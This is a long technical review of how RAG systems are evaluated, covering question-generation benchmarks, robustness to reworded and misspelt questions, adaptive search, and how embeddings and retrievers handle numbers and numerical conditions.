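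To check for significance they used the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which takes pairs of values (here the RAGAS rate and the RAGProbe rate) and calculates how likely chance alone would be to produce differences so lopsided. They obtained p-values of 0.25 across the three datasets and 0.0625 across the five systems. If all $n$ pairs point the same way, the two-sided p-value is

$$p = 2\times\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{n}$$

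and no data can make it smaller. For three pairs this is 0.25 and for five it is 0.0625. RAGProbe had the higher failure rate in every pair, so both results are the strongest the test could give, and at least six pairs would have been necessary to get below 0.05. Sivasothy and colleagues read the values as evidence that performance was fairly consistent across datasets and systems. The test compared two tools for writing questions, however, and the failure rates of the five systems on RAGProbe's questions ran from 45 to 83 per cent.

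They also checked whether each question leads a retriever back to the chunk it came from, and report 90 to 98 per cent validity on this measure, against 85 to 93 per cent for RAGAS. The measure can't detect a question that is ambiguous to a reader. For example, a question about "track 3 of the album" may retrieve the right chunk if the collection of 30 documents has only one album.

In April 2025 Sivasothy and colleagues presented the work at CAIN, a conference on engineering AI systems, under the new title *RAGProbe: Breaking RAG Pipelines with Evaluation Scenarios*. The abstract keeps the 91 per cent figure, but the failure rate for one of the two open-domain datasets, presumably MS MARCO, rises from 62 to 64 per cent. This raises the average advantage over RAGAS per dataset from 51 to 53 per cent. The abstract also gives an advantage of 77 per cent per system, while the preprint's rates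 work out at about 75. These differences are consistent with about six extra failures among the 900 replies and don't change the overall picture.

### Newer models on World Bank reports

In *AfriEconQA*, Ajayi, Alaba and colleagues (2026) tested newer models and separated searching from reading. Their collection is 204 World Bank reports on African economies from 2024 and 2025. Such reports repeat the same indicator for neighbouring years, countries and forecasts, so they resemble the two bridge reports on a larger scale.

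Llama 3.3 70B wrote the questions, with a separate prompt for each of five types. Factoid questions ask for one value or name, and multiple-choice questions offer four options. List questions ask for several items, such as the components of a project. Synthesis questions ask how connected policies or economic causes fit together, and comparison questions set periods, countries or forecasts side by side. The researchers kept a question only if the model had copied supporting text that appears in the report. Three people checked 200 of the 4,138 questions against the original documents. They reached a majority verdict on 198 and judged the reference answer correct in 189 of those.

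The earlier January version of *AfriEconQA* (Ajayi, 2026) has different contents. It used 8,937 questions from 236 reports and tested GPT-4o and a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, so its scores are not comparable with those below.

The current version tests GPT-5.5, DeepSeek v4-pro, Qwen 3.6 35B and Gemma 4 12B on 826 questions in closed-book, oracle and RAG conditions. In the oracle condition, a model gets a passage averaging 29 words. In the RAG condition, it gets the top five 1,000-character chunks from a hybrid of BM25 and dense retrieval.

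The main measure is F1, the harmonic mean of the share of the answer's words that occur in the reference and the share of the reference's words that occur in the answer. If the reference is "14 May 1998" and a model writes "It opened on 14 May 1998", half of the answer's words match and all of the reference's do, so a correct answer gets an F1 of 0.67. Multiple-choice answers are scored by the letter alone, and lists by matching whole items.

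| Question type | GPT-5.5, closed-book | GPT-5.5, oracle | GPT-5.5, RAG | Other three models, RAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | 0.782 | 0.916 | 0.866 | 0.771–0.877 |
| Factoid | 0.173 | 0.825 | 0.761 | 0.689–0.707 |
| Comparison | 0.378 | 0.495 | 0.533 | 0.455–0.498 |
| Synthesis | 0.276 | 0.401 | 0.399 | 0.397–0.428 |
| List | 0.220 | 0.393 | 0.305 | 0.082–0.104 |
| All types | 0.364 | 0.634 | 0.594 | 0.502–0.541 |

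Multiple-choice questions have the highest scores, but little of that is due to retrieval. Without any documents, GPT-5.5 chose the right letter 78 per cent of the time and the other three models did so 70 to 77 per cent of the time, whereas guessing would give 25 per cent. Either the wrong options were easy to rule out or the models knew enough economics to do so. Factoid questions are a better test of the whole system. GPT-5.5 scored 0.173 on them without documents and 0.761 with retrieved ones, so it must have taken most of its answers from the reports.

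Models scored poorly on list questions even when they were given the evidence. Ajayi and colleagues give two reasons. First, models stop early. Asked for the five components of a project in Guinea-Bissau, one model named three when given the oracle passage and two when given the retrieved chunks. Second, models replace official titles with loose descriptions, which the scoring rule fails to match. Stopping early can't explain scores near 0.1, because an answer that names two of five items exactly as the reference does gets an F1 of 0.57. Paraphrased items, wrong items and refusals must account for most of the loss, and a human reader would probably accept some of the paraphrases.

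As in RAGProbe, the question types differ in content as well as form, but here the scoring rule also varies by type. A synthesis answer, unlike a multiple-choice answer, can be correct even if its wording differs from the reference. A language-model judge gave GPT-5.5's RAG answers an average score of 0.721, well above their F1. Ajayi and colleagues treat the judge's score as secondary, and they identify the judge as Llama 3.3 70B in one place and Gemini 3.7 Flash in another.

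### The right report but the wrong passage

Ajayi and colleagues measured the search separately. Hybrid retrieval returned a chunk from the correct report among the first five results for 95.9 per cent of questions, but a chunk containing the supporting evidence for only 49.8 per cent. The corresponding figures were 91.0 and 41.9 per cent for BM25 alone, and 94.7 and 48.8 per cent for dense retrieval alone. They conclude that finding the exact chunk is the main bottleneck.

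The answer scores suggest a smaller loss. If GPT-5.5 had matched its oracle score whenever the evidence chunk was present and its closed-book score whenever it was missing, its RAG score would have been about 0.50, roughly halfway between the closed-book score of 0.364 and the oracle score of 0.634. It was 0.594. World Bank reports often repeat a figure in a summary, a table and the main text, so a chunk that the researchers did not count as evidence could still hold the answer. A model can also score higher with retrieved chunks than with the oracle passage. Gemma scored 0.502 with the chunks and 0.400 with the passage, presumably because a passage of some 29 words can leave out context that the question needs.

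Some failures do come from a neighbouring passage. A RAG system gave Ghana's projected poverty rate for 2025 as 53.8 per cent, a planning target from the same report, instead of the projection of 53.3. It said Malawi would lose 15.7 per cent of GDP by 2050 under business as usual, but that figure belongs to a different climate scenario, and the reference answer was 15.8. For Somalia's inflation rate in 2024, it gave the annual average of 5.5 per cent instead of the reference answer, the December figure of 5.6.

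Ajayi and colleagues present all three as errors, but their exact-match rule accepts numbers within 1 per cent of the reference. The wrong figures for Ghana and Malawi are within that margin and would pass. The figure for Somalia would fail, although the question as printed asks only for the inflation rate in 2024, and the average is a reasonable answer to that.

### Comparing 2024 with 2026

In both RAGProbe and *AfriEconQA*, systems did best on multiple choice, next best on single facts and worst on requests for several things at once. The two sets of figures can't be used to measure how much systems improved between the papers. An F1 of 0.761 on factoid questions does not mean a failure rate of 24 per cent, because correct answers lose marks for extra words. *AfriEconQA* has no compound or unanswerable questions, and RAGProbe has no lists.

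The documents also differ, and they can affect failure rates as much as the model does. In *RAG-TESTER*, GPT-3.5 Turbo with text-embedding-ada-002, the pair used in Quivr and Ragflow, failed on 38 per cent of questions about real PDF files and 21 per cent of questions about PDF files written by a language model.

*RAG-TESTER* compared older and newer models on the same 3,000 questions. With the embedding model held fixed, the failure rate was 30 per cent for GPT-3.5 Turbo, 25 per cent for GPT-4o Mini and GPT-5 Nano, and 19 per cent for GPT-4.1 Mini. Changing only the generator from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4.1 Mini therefore removed more than a third of the failures, though the newest model, GPT-5 Nano, did less well. Replacing the embedding model with the newer text-embedding-3-large did not help GPT-3.5 Turbo, which then failed on 32 per cent. *RAG-TESTER* searches only the document that a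 question came from. It also doesn't sort its questions into RAGProbe's forms, so it can't show which forms improved.

*MatClaw* (2026) found a larger gain from newer models on 300 questions about pymatgen, a materials science software library. Every model received the same retrieved text. Accuracy was 87.7 per cent for the oldest model, 96.3 to 96.7 per cent for the next generation and 98.0 to 98.7 per cent for the newest, which included GPT-5.2. *MatClaw* attributes the rise to better use of the retrieved text, but accuracy without retrieval also rose, so some of the gain may come from the newer models' prior knowledge of the library.

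Do Rosario, Younes and Pires (2026), in *Why RAGs Hallucinate*, put 1,000 short factual questions to three commercial products, with one web document per question in the collection. OpenAI's product (with GPT-5.4) answered 94.8 per cent correctly, Google's (with Gemini 3 Flash) 96.8 per cent and CustomGPT.ai's (with Claude Sonnet 4.6) 86.6 per cent. Without documents, GPT-5.4 answered 28.6 per cent correctly. RAGProbe's systems, tested earlier, failed on 40 to 45 per cent of their number and date questions, but the gap reflects different questions and marking as well as better systems. *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (2026) examined a system that answers more demanding questions, about research papers, and found that numerically intensive questions accounted for a disproportionate share of the failures.

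Systems show little sign of general improvement on unanswerable questions. For 18 of the 1,000 questions, the collected document did not contain the answer, and Do Rosario and colleagues put each of these to every product three times. CustomGPT.ai's product answered anyway in 17 per cent of the trials, OpenAI's in 22 per cent and Google's in 98 per cent. The gap between the highest and lowest rates is almost the same as the gap between Quivr and Danswer in 2024. The researchers work for CustomGPT.ai, and with 54 trials per product, its lead over OpenAI could be due to chance. They also told the OpenAI and Google products to decline when the documents had no answer, but their own product did not receive this instruction. As in RAGProbe, an answer from memory counts as a failure even if it is true, and 33 of the 53 answers that Google's product gave were correct.

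## The same question reworded

RAGProbe and *AfriEconQA* used different facts for each form of question, whereas tests of rewording keep the fact the same. "When did the Marlow Bridge open?", "Tell me when the Marlow Bridge opened" and "wen did the Marlow Brigde open" all have the same answer in the same passage. The main doubts about these tests are whether the rewriting kept the meaning and whether the marking was fair.

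### Tone, style and spelling

Cao, Bhandari and colleagues (2025), in *Out of Style*, varied how formal, readable, polite and grammatical questions were. For each property, they took 5,000 questions from each of four public question sets. For the first three properties, GPT-4o mini rewrote every question with three different prompts. For example, "Who is the author of Dolores Claiborne?" became "Hey, do you happen to know who wrote Dolores Claiborne? I'm kinda curious!" They made questions less grammatical by adding random typing errors or by machine-translating them into Afrikaans and back. They kept a rewrite only if its embedding stayed close to the original's.

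They tested two dense retrievers, Contriever and ModernBERT Embed, with nine open models from 2024 in the Gemma 2, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families. The table gives the results for ModernBERT with the largest model, Qwen2.5-72B, averaged over the four question sets. The figures are relative, so a drop from 60 to 54 per cent correct counts as a loss of 10 per cent. String matching accepts an answer that contains the reference answer. The LLM judge was GPT-5-mini.

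| Change to the question | Loss in recall@5 (%) | Loss in correct answers, string matching (%) | Loss in correct answers, LLM judge (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translated into Afrikaans and back | 20 | 26 | 24 |
| Typing errors | 15 | 11 | 11 |
| Harder to read | 14 | 14 | 14 |
| Less formal | 12 | 12 | 6 |
| More polite | 6 | 8 | 4 |

The loss from a casual or polite tone was only about half as large when the judge marked the answers as when string matching did. On MS MARCO, a set of queries typed into Bing, the loss for informal questions was 21 per cent under string matching and 4 per cent under the judge. Tone seems to change how models phrase their answers more than whether the answers are right. Requiring the whole answer to equal the reference exaggerates the effect further. On Natural Questions, a set of Google queries, the loss for polite questions was 45 per cent under that rule and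 below 10 per cent under string matching. The losses from typing errors, translation and hard-to-read questions changed little with the marking method, so they are more likely to be real.

Translation hurt results the most, but it probably changed what some questions asked. In one example from the study, "HMS Blankney" came back from Afrikaans as "HMS Blankey". Two annotators checked 250 rewrites of all kinds and judged that 95 to 97 per cent of the translated questions kept their meaning, but their rule allowed up to two changed characters in a name, so "Blankey" would pass. They did not check PopQA, a set of questions about people, places and works, where translation hurt results the most. A few other rewrites also changed the question slightly. One query asked in what form animals store complex carbohydrates, and its polite version asked how they store them.

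The order of the rows in the table is less certain than the losses. Each loss compares the same questions before and after the change, but the filters kept different questions for each kind of change. ModernBERT's recall@5 on the original PopQA questions was 0.741 for those in the formality test and 0.628 for those in the typing test, so the formality test started with easier questions.

### Does the search fail, or the reading?

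Rewording a question can harm a RAG system both when it retrieves documents and when it answers from them. Cao and colleagues found that rewording PopQA questions made RAG systems lose an average of 22.5 per cent of their correct answers, compared with 10.8 per cent for the same models without documents. They concluded that the retriever is the main weakness.

Perçin and colleagues tested the parts separately, with four retrievers and three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. GPT-4o made questions more formal, padded them with redundant information or made them ambiguous. A program simulated typing errors by replacing letters with their neighbours on the keyboard in 10 or 25 per cent of the words. The table shows recall@5, in per cent, for a dense retriever (BGE Base) and for BM25 on HotpotQA, a set of multi-hop questions.

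| Question | BGE Base | BM25 |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 71.8 | 60.8 |
| More formal | 69.3 | 54.2 |
| Redundant information added | 66.9 | 44.7 |
| Ambiguous | 64.5 | 49.4 |
| Errors in 10% of words | 62.9 | 54.3 |
| Errors in 25% of words | 47.8 | 41.9 |

Adding redundant information to a question hurt BM25 much more than the dense retriever. One padded question about the dates of the Cannes Film Festival also mentioned cinema, industry professionals and a picturesque city in France. BM25 counts matches on all of those words, so passages about French cities and the film industry rank higher. The dense retriever uses a single embedding of the whole question, which the padding changes less.

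Perçin and colleagues also concluded that BM25 withstands typing errors better than dense retrieval. BM25 did lose fewer points on HotpotQA, but the relative losses were nearly equal, at 31 per cent for BM25 and 34 per cent for BGE Base. On Natural Questions BM25 lost 52 per cent and BGE Base 47 per cent, and on BioASQ, a biomedical set, BM25 lost 34 per cent and BGE Base 23 per cent. BM25 is vulnerable to typing errors because it matches exact words. If someone types "Marlpw" for "Marlow", no chunk contains the word, and the most heavily weighted term in the question contributes nothing to the ranking.

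To see which part drives the whole system's failures, they correlated the change in its score with the change in each part's score. On Natural Questions, with BGE Base and Llama 3.1 8B, changes in the system's score correlated more strongly with changes in the retriever's score (0.27 to 0.40) than with changes in the score of the model given the gold passage (0.03 to 0.15). On BioASQ, typing errors again affected the system mostly through retrieval, but redundant and ambiguous wording affected it mostly through the model's reading of the passages. Some of the ambiguous variants also changed the meaning of the question. "When might the Cannes Film Festival be held?" is a slightly different question from "when does it take place", and some variants replaced "rapper" with "artist".

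In *RARE*, Zeng, Cao and colleagues (2025) compared changes to the question with changes to the documents. They tested nine models on 6,000 questions, using a collection of company filings, economic surveys and reports on housing programmes. A system passes if it answers correctly when the answer is in its memory or the documents, and otherwise states that the information is missing. For one score, they changed the question and always supplied the gold passage. For another, they kept the question and changed the documents by paraphrasing the passage, deleting the answer from it or substituting real search results.

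All nine models scored higher when the question changed (0.549 to 0.645) than when the documents did (0.363 to 0.506). GPT-4.1, for example, scored 0.645 and 0.438. Zeng and colleagues call documents the weakest point of every system, but the two tests are not equally hard. When the answer is deleted from the documents, a model has to notice that it is missing, while a reworded question still comes with the passage that answers it. The question test also leaves out the search, where Cao and colleagues found most of the damage. Its scores are evidence that models read fairly well despite odd wording, but they don't measure how a complete system copes with it.

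### Systems that decide when to search

In the tests so far, the system searches exactly once for each question. *How You Ask Matters! Adaptive RAG Robustness to Query Variations* (Jang, Sundriyal and colleagues, 2026) studied two adaptive systems, which choose when to search and what to search for. DRAGIN monitors the model's confidence in each word it writes and searches when confidence drops. In Search-o1, the model writes search queries as part of its reasoning. The study used Llama 3.1 8B and QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, and included a smaller test of GPT-4o mini.

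They took 500 questions from each of six public sets and made six variants of each question. They changed style, spelling and grammar, and also turned questions into commands and statements. For example, "Who is the child of the director of film Mukhyamantri (1996 Film)?" became "Name the child of the director..." and "I want to know who is the child of the director...". Twelve researchers also rewrote 100 questions from each set in their own words, with two rewrites per question.

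For up to 55 per cent of questions, at least one of the two human rewrites changed the system's decision on whether to search, so the flip rate for a single rewrite is between 27.5 and 55 per cent. Random variation in the model's output does not explain these changes, because the rate on one set, SQuAD, was still 44.6 per cent when the model always chose its most probable next word.

A changed decision doesn't always change the answer. For Search-o1 with QwQ-32B on 2WikiMultiHopQA, whose questions combine facts from several Wikipedia pages, accuracy over three runs averaged 62.2 per cent on the original questions and 57.5 per cent on the human rewrites. Spelling errors reduced accuracy more, from 63.4 to 50.6 per cent in the main run and from 62.2 to 49.0 per cent in the three-run average. They also made systems overconfident, and in up to 9.4 per cent of cases a system skipped a search it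 needed.

Rewording questions as commands or statements lowered accuracy very little on this set, to 63.7 and 63.4 per cent, probably because both forms keep the names and nearly all the other words of the original. Commands also usually produced the answers closest in meaning to those for the original question, with an average similarity of 0.559 on this set, compared with 0.499 for misspelt questions. Part of the gap between 0.559 and 1 arises because the model's answers vary from run to run. The size of that part is unknown, because Jang and colleagues do not report how similar two answers to the identical question would be.

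When questions in the same set were reworded as commands, the number of calls to the language model differed from the number for the original question by an average of 120 per cent, about the same as for bad grammar. On Natural Questions, the same system scored 53.5 per cent on the originals and 59.6 per cent on the misspelt versions. This difference is hard to interpret. The originals' score had a standard deviation of 8.6 points between runs, so something other than wording must have affected it.

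### How a rewording can lead a search astray

Jang and colleagues propose a chain of causes for the failures on human rewrites:

1. People tend to shorten a question, and the model finds their wording less predictable.
2. The later search queries that the model writes drift away from those it wrote for the original question.
3. The drifted queries fail to retrieve a gold passage.
4. The model lacks the evidence and answers wrongly.

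Their example asks which of two films, *Harvest: 3,000 Years* or *The Adventures of Priscilla, Queen of the Desert*, had the older director. A person rewrote it as "Who was born first director of", followed by the two titles. For both wordings, QwQ-32B first searched for the director of each film and found useful passages. With the original question, it then searched for the birth year of the director of *Harvest*, but with the rewrite it searched for that film's director again and found no gold passage. Its fourth search for the rewrite was for a Korean director of the film, which is Ethiopian, and that search also failed.

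The example clearly illustrates drift, but it is a poor test of rewording because the original asks for a film and the rewrite asks for a person. A reply that correctly named Haile Gerima, who directed *Harvest*, could fail because the marking rule requires the film's title. The search for the original question also went wrong. Its fourth query was for the birth year of Giuliano Carnimeo, an Italian director who made neither film, yet Jang and colleagues count that search as a success. The instructions allowed the writers of the variants to lose or add information, so other rewrites may also differ in meaning.

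The statistical evidence for the chain is weak. The table gives Spearman's ρ, which measures how closely two rankings agree on a scale from −1 to 1. All figures are for Search-o1. "Similarity" means how close the search queries are to those for the original question.

| Link in the chain | ρ |
|---|---|
| Unpredictable wording and similarity | −0.15 |
| Length of the question and similarity | 0.29 |
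| Similarity and the share of searches that miss the gold passage | −0.35 |
| Share of searches that miss and performance on the answer | −0.20 |

Squaring ρ gives a rough idea of how much of the variation in one ranking the other accounts for. It is 12 per cent for the strongest link in the table and 4 per cent for the last. If length affected answers only through this chain, and the links were simple and linear, the correlation between length and performance would be about 0.29 × 0.35 × 0.20, or 0.02. Jang and colleagues also report a stronger correlation, −0.75, between similarity and how far the retrieved documents diverge from those for the original question. That link is close to automatic, because different queries to the same search engine return different documents.

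The correlations may also have a common cause. A question about an obscure film may be hard to rephrase, search for and answer, even if none of these difficulties causes the others. An experiment could test this by giving the system the reworded question but the original question's search queries. If accuracy recovered, the drift in the queries would have caused the errors.

### Larger models, rewritten queries and reranking

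Larger models cope better with changed questions when they are given the right passage. *RARE* tested this by always supplying the gold passage, and the score rose with size within every model family, from 0.563 for GPT-4.1 nano to 0.645 for GPT-4.1 and from 0.575 to 0.631 for Qwen3 models of 4 and 32 billion parameters. In complete systems, size helps less consistently. On PopQA, Cao and colleagues found that Qwen2.5 lost 22 per cent of its correct answers at 3 billion parameters and 16 per cent at 72 billion when questions were hard to read, but 33 and 34 per cent when they were translated. A larger model can make sense of a convoluted question, but it can't use a passage that the search missed. In the adaptive systems, QwQ-32B was far more accurate than Llama 3.1 8B on 2WikiMultiHopQA with Search-o1, but spelling errors reduced its accuracy by 21 per cent, compared with 16 per cent for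 Llama.

The newest generators in these four studies date from 2025. Rewording also affected a newer model, GPT-5.4-mini, on Gu and Chen's logic questions, but that test involved no search.

A system can also rewrite the question before searching. Cao and colleagues tried HyDE, in which a language model invents an answer and the system searches with that text. Akarsu and colleagues also used this method on financial reports. With ModernBERT, HyDE raised Recall@5 by 2.6 per cent on average for most kinds of reworded question, but lowered it by 11 per cent for translated questions and by 5.4 per cent for the original questions. Cao and colleagues judged the benefit insufficient.

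Their figures for Contriever, the weaker retriever, are more encouraging. On misspelt PopQA questions, HyDE raised recall@5 from 0.429 to 0.597, and the gap between misspelt and original questions shrank from 28 to 7 per cent. The passage HyDE invents presumably spells the words correctly. Translated questions improved only from 0.422 to 0.446 and stayed about 30 per cent behind the originals. This would be expected if translation had damaged the names, because a passage about "HMS Blankey" does not help the retriever find HMS Blankney.

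Reranking helped more consistently. In the same study, a reranker raised recall@5 by 16.6 per cent for reworded questions and 7.4 per cent for originals, and the share of correct answers by 8.5 and 1.8 per cent. Reranking works because rewording often pushes the right passage down the list without removing it. With Contriever, typing errors reduced recall by 22 per cent in the first five results but by only 12 per cent in the first hundred, so a reranker that examines more candidates can recover some of the loss. Reworded questions still did worse than the originals after reranking. Cao and colleagues tested both remedies in fixed pipelines, where the system searches once, so the results don't show whether either would stop the drift that Jang and colleagues describe.

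A spell checker in front of the retriever can fix spelling errors, but Perçin and colleagues point out that it takes extra computation and can mishandle specialist vocabulary, as existing checkers often do with "agentic". In the ministry's folder, a spell checker might wrongly change "Ostrey Bridge" to "Osprey Bridge" and cause the retrieval failure it was meant to prevent.

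## Questions whose answer or condition is a number

Numerical questions that look alike can need very different amounts of work. Suppose a folder holds reports on a ministry's 60 bridges. "What did the Marlow Bridge cost?" requires one figure from one report, while "What did the ministry's bridges cost on average?" requires a figure from every report. Numerical questions about these bridges can require four different kinds of work.

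| Demand | Question | Work for the system | Where it is likely to fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy a stated number | What did the Marlow Bridge cost? | Find one sentence and copy 42.5 million | Chunking and retrieval, because 59 other reports contain nearly the same sentence |
| Satisfy a condition | Which bridges cost over 40 million euros? | Find the passages whose figure passes the test | Retrieval, because the ranking does not compare quantities |
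| Calculate | How much more did the Marlow Bridge cost than the Ostrey Bridge? | Find two figures and subtract, giving 3.8 million | Retrieval of both figures, then the generator's arithmetic |
| Count or average | What did the bridges cost on average? | Find all 60 costs | The limit of k chunks |

RAGProbe's number questions asked only for stated figures, so its failure rates are no guide to the other three demands.

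### Copying one figure from many near-copies

Copying a figure is easy once the right passage is in the prompt, but finding that passage is harder when many passages differ only in their figures, as in *AfriEconQA*.

Tamang, Vyas and Hazarika (2026), in *Beyond Top-K*, measured the problem in the 780-page accounts of the Indian state of Gujarat for 2024–25. Table rows make up 86.8 per cent of the document's lines, and its 58,791 numbers take only 15,960 distinct values. The unit for a figure is in a header a median of 13 lines above it. Some headers give lakh (100,000 rupees) and others crore (10 million), so a figure in a chunk without its header is uncertain by a factor of 100.

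Small chunks are the most likely to lose the header that gives a figure's unit. When Tamang and colleagues cut the report every 800 characters, 67.4 per cent of the chunks with figures had no unit, compared with 5.4 per cent at 4,000 characters. They then wrote a chunker that copies the nearest unit and year headers into each chunk. At 2,000 characters it reduced the share of chunks without a unit from 18.0 to 0.3 per cent, but 28.9 per cent still had no year. They treat the missing years as a limit of chunking itself, but their chunker looked back at most 200 lines, so a longer search might have recovered more of them.

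The paper that introduces READ compares five systems on 51 new questions about the report, all with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the generator. READ uses no embeddings. Its agent looks at the document's outline, searches for strings and reads the line ranges it selects. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, with the 24 questions that ask for one printed figure shown separately.

| System | One printed figure (24 questions) | All 51 questions |
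|---|---|---|
| READ | 70.8 | 58.8 |
| BM25 | 62.5 | 51.0 |
| Hybrid with a reranker | 20.8 | 29.4 |
| Agent with dense search | 16.7 | 27.5 |
| Dense retrieval | 12.5 | 15.7 |

On printed figures, READ answered 17 of 24 questions correctly and dense retrieval answered 3. The 95 per cent confidence intervals are wide (about 51 to 85 per cent and 4 to 31 per cent) but don't overlap.

There are several reasons to think the true gap is smaller. READ's designers also wrote the questions. An earlier set of 25 questions showed no significant difference between any two systems, and the designers then added kinds of questions they knew were hard for chunk-based retrieval. As the set grew, dense retrieval's accuracy fell from 24.0 to 15.7 per cent. They disclose all this, and also that dense retrieval reached 35.3 per cent on the full set when it returned 16 chunks instead of 8. The embedding model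 used for dense retrieval, bge-base-en-v1.5, is small and old.

BM25 got 15 of the 24 lookups right, two fewer than READ, at about a third of READ's cost per question, and the two did not differ significantly on the full set. The test is therefore good evidence that matching words beats matching embeddings on this report, but not that an agent beats BM25. Row labels and statement titles appear word for word in both the question and the document, as company names did in the financial test by Akarsu and colleagues.

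Hybrid search did better than BM25 in that earlier test but much worse here, probably because the dense ranking was too poor to be worth merging. Under reciprocal rank fusion, a chunk that BM25 ranks first and dense retrieval misses scores 1/61, or 0.016. A chunk that both methods rank twentieth scores 2/80, or 0.025, and moves ahead of it. The reranker evidently did not correct these ranking errors. Repeated searching did not help much either, since the agent with dense search found only one more printed figure than a single dense search did.

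Converting a document to text sometimes corrupts its numbers before any search begins. When Tamang and colleagues converted the PDF, an interest rate printed as 11.00 became 1100, and the decimal point ended up in the table cell below. Errors of this size affected only 11 rows, but no retriever can correct them.

### Why embeddings lose numbers

A language model stores a separate vector for each token in a table with no built-in order. *Numeracy in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that nothing guarantees the vector for 10 any particular relation to those for 9 and 11. Models learn some sense of magnitude from their training text, but that text has many round numbers, common dates and small integers and few long figures. A tokeniser may also split a long figure into pieces, such as "1,100" into "1", a comma and "100", so that no single token shows the size of the number.

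A number is also only a small part of the content represented by a chunk's single vector. In *Revealing the Numeracy Gap*, Deng, Duan and colleagues (2025) showed this with 1,000 copies of a sentence about a shareholder, identical except for a number from 1 to 1,000. Sentences with neighbouring numbers had almost the same embeddings. Embeddings of the neighbouring numbers alone were easier to tell apart.

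Training an embedding model to capture details can make it worse at other tasks. *Dense Retrievers Can Fail on Simple Queries* (2025) trained a small model on both keywords and summaries of image captions. Its score for finding captions rose from 78.9 to 91.8 on nDCG@10, which gives more credit to relevant results near the top of the first ten. But its score on a product search test fell from 64.6 to 60.2. The experiment did not involve numbers, but it suggests that a general embedding model cannot easily give them more weight without getting worse at something else.

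Embeddings mostly preserve how a number is written. Opitz and Michail (2026), in *Embedding Models Measure in Peculiar Ways*, tested 24 embedding models on short phrases such as "5 meters". In two widely used models, "2.5 meters" was closer to "7.5 meters" than to "3 meters". On average, the models correctly judged which of two measurements was closer to a third 68 per cent of the time. The best model reached 75 per cent, and guessing gives 50. In a separate experiment with bare numbers, similarity followed the numbers' characters or tokens more closely than their values in 19 of the 24 models. Newer and larger models were not clearly better. For example, Qwen3's 8-billion-parameter embedding model scored slightly lower than its 0.6-billion version.

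A retriever that matches numbers by appearance can mislead a search for bridges that cost over 40 million euros. It would rank a footbridge that cost 4.0 million above the Marlow Bridge, which cost 42.5 million, because "4.0" differs from "40" by one character and "42.5" differs by three. However, sensitivity to appearance can help when the search is for an exact figure. Opitz and Michail note that it is useful for product codes and version numbers, and it would also help someone who remembers the figure 42.5 and wants to know which bridge it belongs to.

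### Testing whether embeddings respect a condition

Deng and colleagues built a test called EmbedNum-1K to measure how well embeddings handle numerical conditions. They started from questions that people had written for financial databases, each paired with a database query. They kept the 545 whose query contained "greater than" or "less than", exactly one number and no date. For each one, the model DeepSeek-V3.1 wrote a version with the comparison reversed. From the results they selected 1,000 questions, half with "above" and half with "below". The model then wrote two answers to each question that differed only in the number:

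- Question: Which stocks have a P/E ratio above 200?
- Correct answer: Stock ABC has a P/E of 220.
- Wrong answer: Stock ABC has a P/E of 180.

An embedding model passes an item if its vector for the question is closer to the correct answer than to the wrong one, so guessing gives an accuracy of 0.5. Average accuracy across 13 models and 18 ways of writing the numbers was 0.54. Models built from large language models averaged 0.56, and older, smaller ones averaged 0.51. On the original version, which used whole numbers from 1 to 999, 11 of the 13 models scored within about 0.03 of chance, which is roughly the margin of error for 1,000 items. Extra training on financial text gave no clear benefit.

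The number's format affected accuracy more than most differences between models did. Accuracy averaged 0.62 for numbers such as 0.8, but 0.50 for four-digit integers, and it generally fell as the number of significant digits rose. Deng and colleagues also report that models treat 8% and 0.08 differently. Individual models do, but they vary in which form they handle better. Fin-E5, a model trained for finance, scored 67.9 per cent with the percentage sign and 58.4 per cent with the decimal, while NV-Embed-v2 scored 66.6 and 70.6. Averaged over all 13 models, the two forms are almost level, at 59.7 and 58.3 per cent. The test compares accuracy between formats, so it doesn't show whether a question that contains "8%" will find a document that contains "0.08".

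Models did markedly better on "above" questions than on "below" questions, possibly because they lean towards the larger number whatever the question asks. A model that always preferred the larger number would get every "above" question right and every "below" question wrong, and average exactly 0.5, so scores near chance may hide a consistent bias.

A RAG system can still answer correctly when its retriever scores low on EmbedNum-1K. If the folder held only the Marlow and Ostrey reports, the retriever could return both and the generator could discard the bridge that cost 38.7 million. The weakness becomes serious when the collection has many more candidates than fit in the prompt, because the retriever then fills the top k with passages about bridge costs in general, whether or not they meet the numeric condition.

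### Training a retriever on numerical conditions

Researchers can train a retriever to do better. Fujimaki and Kato (2026), in *NumColBERT*, started from ColBERT, a retriever that keeps one vector for each token instead of one for the whole chunk. ColBERT compares each question token $q_i$ with every token $d_j$ in a chunk, keeps the best match and adds up the results:

$$S(Q,D)=\sum_i \max_j\; q_i\cdot d_j$$

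This keeps the number separate, but it is only one term in the sum. Suppose the question is "bridges costing over 40 million euros", and five of its six words match the Marlow and Ostrey chunks equally well, at 0.9 each. If "40" matches the Marlow figure at 0.7 and the Ostrey figure at 0.5, the totals are 5.2 and 5.0. Slightly better matches on the other words could reverse the order.

NumColBERT makes two main changes:

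1. **A gate** multiplies the vector of each number in the question by a learned factor. With a factor of 3, the totals in the example become 6.6 and 6.0, so the gap is three times as wide. The factor can also be small, which is useful when a number is part of a product name and sets no condition.
2. **An extra training objective** moves the question's number closer to passages with a compatible figure and away from the others. Without a sensible ordering of figures, the gate would only amplify a bad comparison.

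Each training example combines a question with a condition, a sentence that meets the condition, and a sentence about the same quantity in the same unit that does not. For the bridge question, the Marlow and Ostrey sentences would make a good pair. The model also learns to predict each number's unit, size and comparison (equal, above or below). The gate acts only on the question, so the document index keeps the ordinary ColBERT format.

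Fujimaki and Kato tested the model on two sets of sentences with numerical questions, one from news articles (420 questions) and one from medical records (210). The table gives nDCG@10 on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Retriever | News | Medical records |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| ColBERT, trained on the same examples | 0.50 | 0.44 |
| DeepQuant, which extracts quantities and scores them separately | 0.59 | 0.44 |
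| NumColBERT | 0.59 | 0.50 |

Much of the gain comes from the training examples. ColBERT scored 0.30 on the news set without them and 0.50 with them, and NumColBERT's additions raised the score to 0.59. Removing the extra objective lowered it to 0.52, and removing the gate lowered it to 0.55. The objective worked at least as well when Fujimaki and Kato counted any passage with the right unit as a match, even if its figure failed the condition. So the objective may mainly teach the model about units, and the sentence triples may do more to teach it about size.

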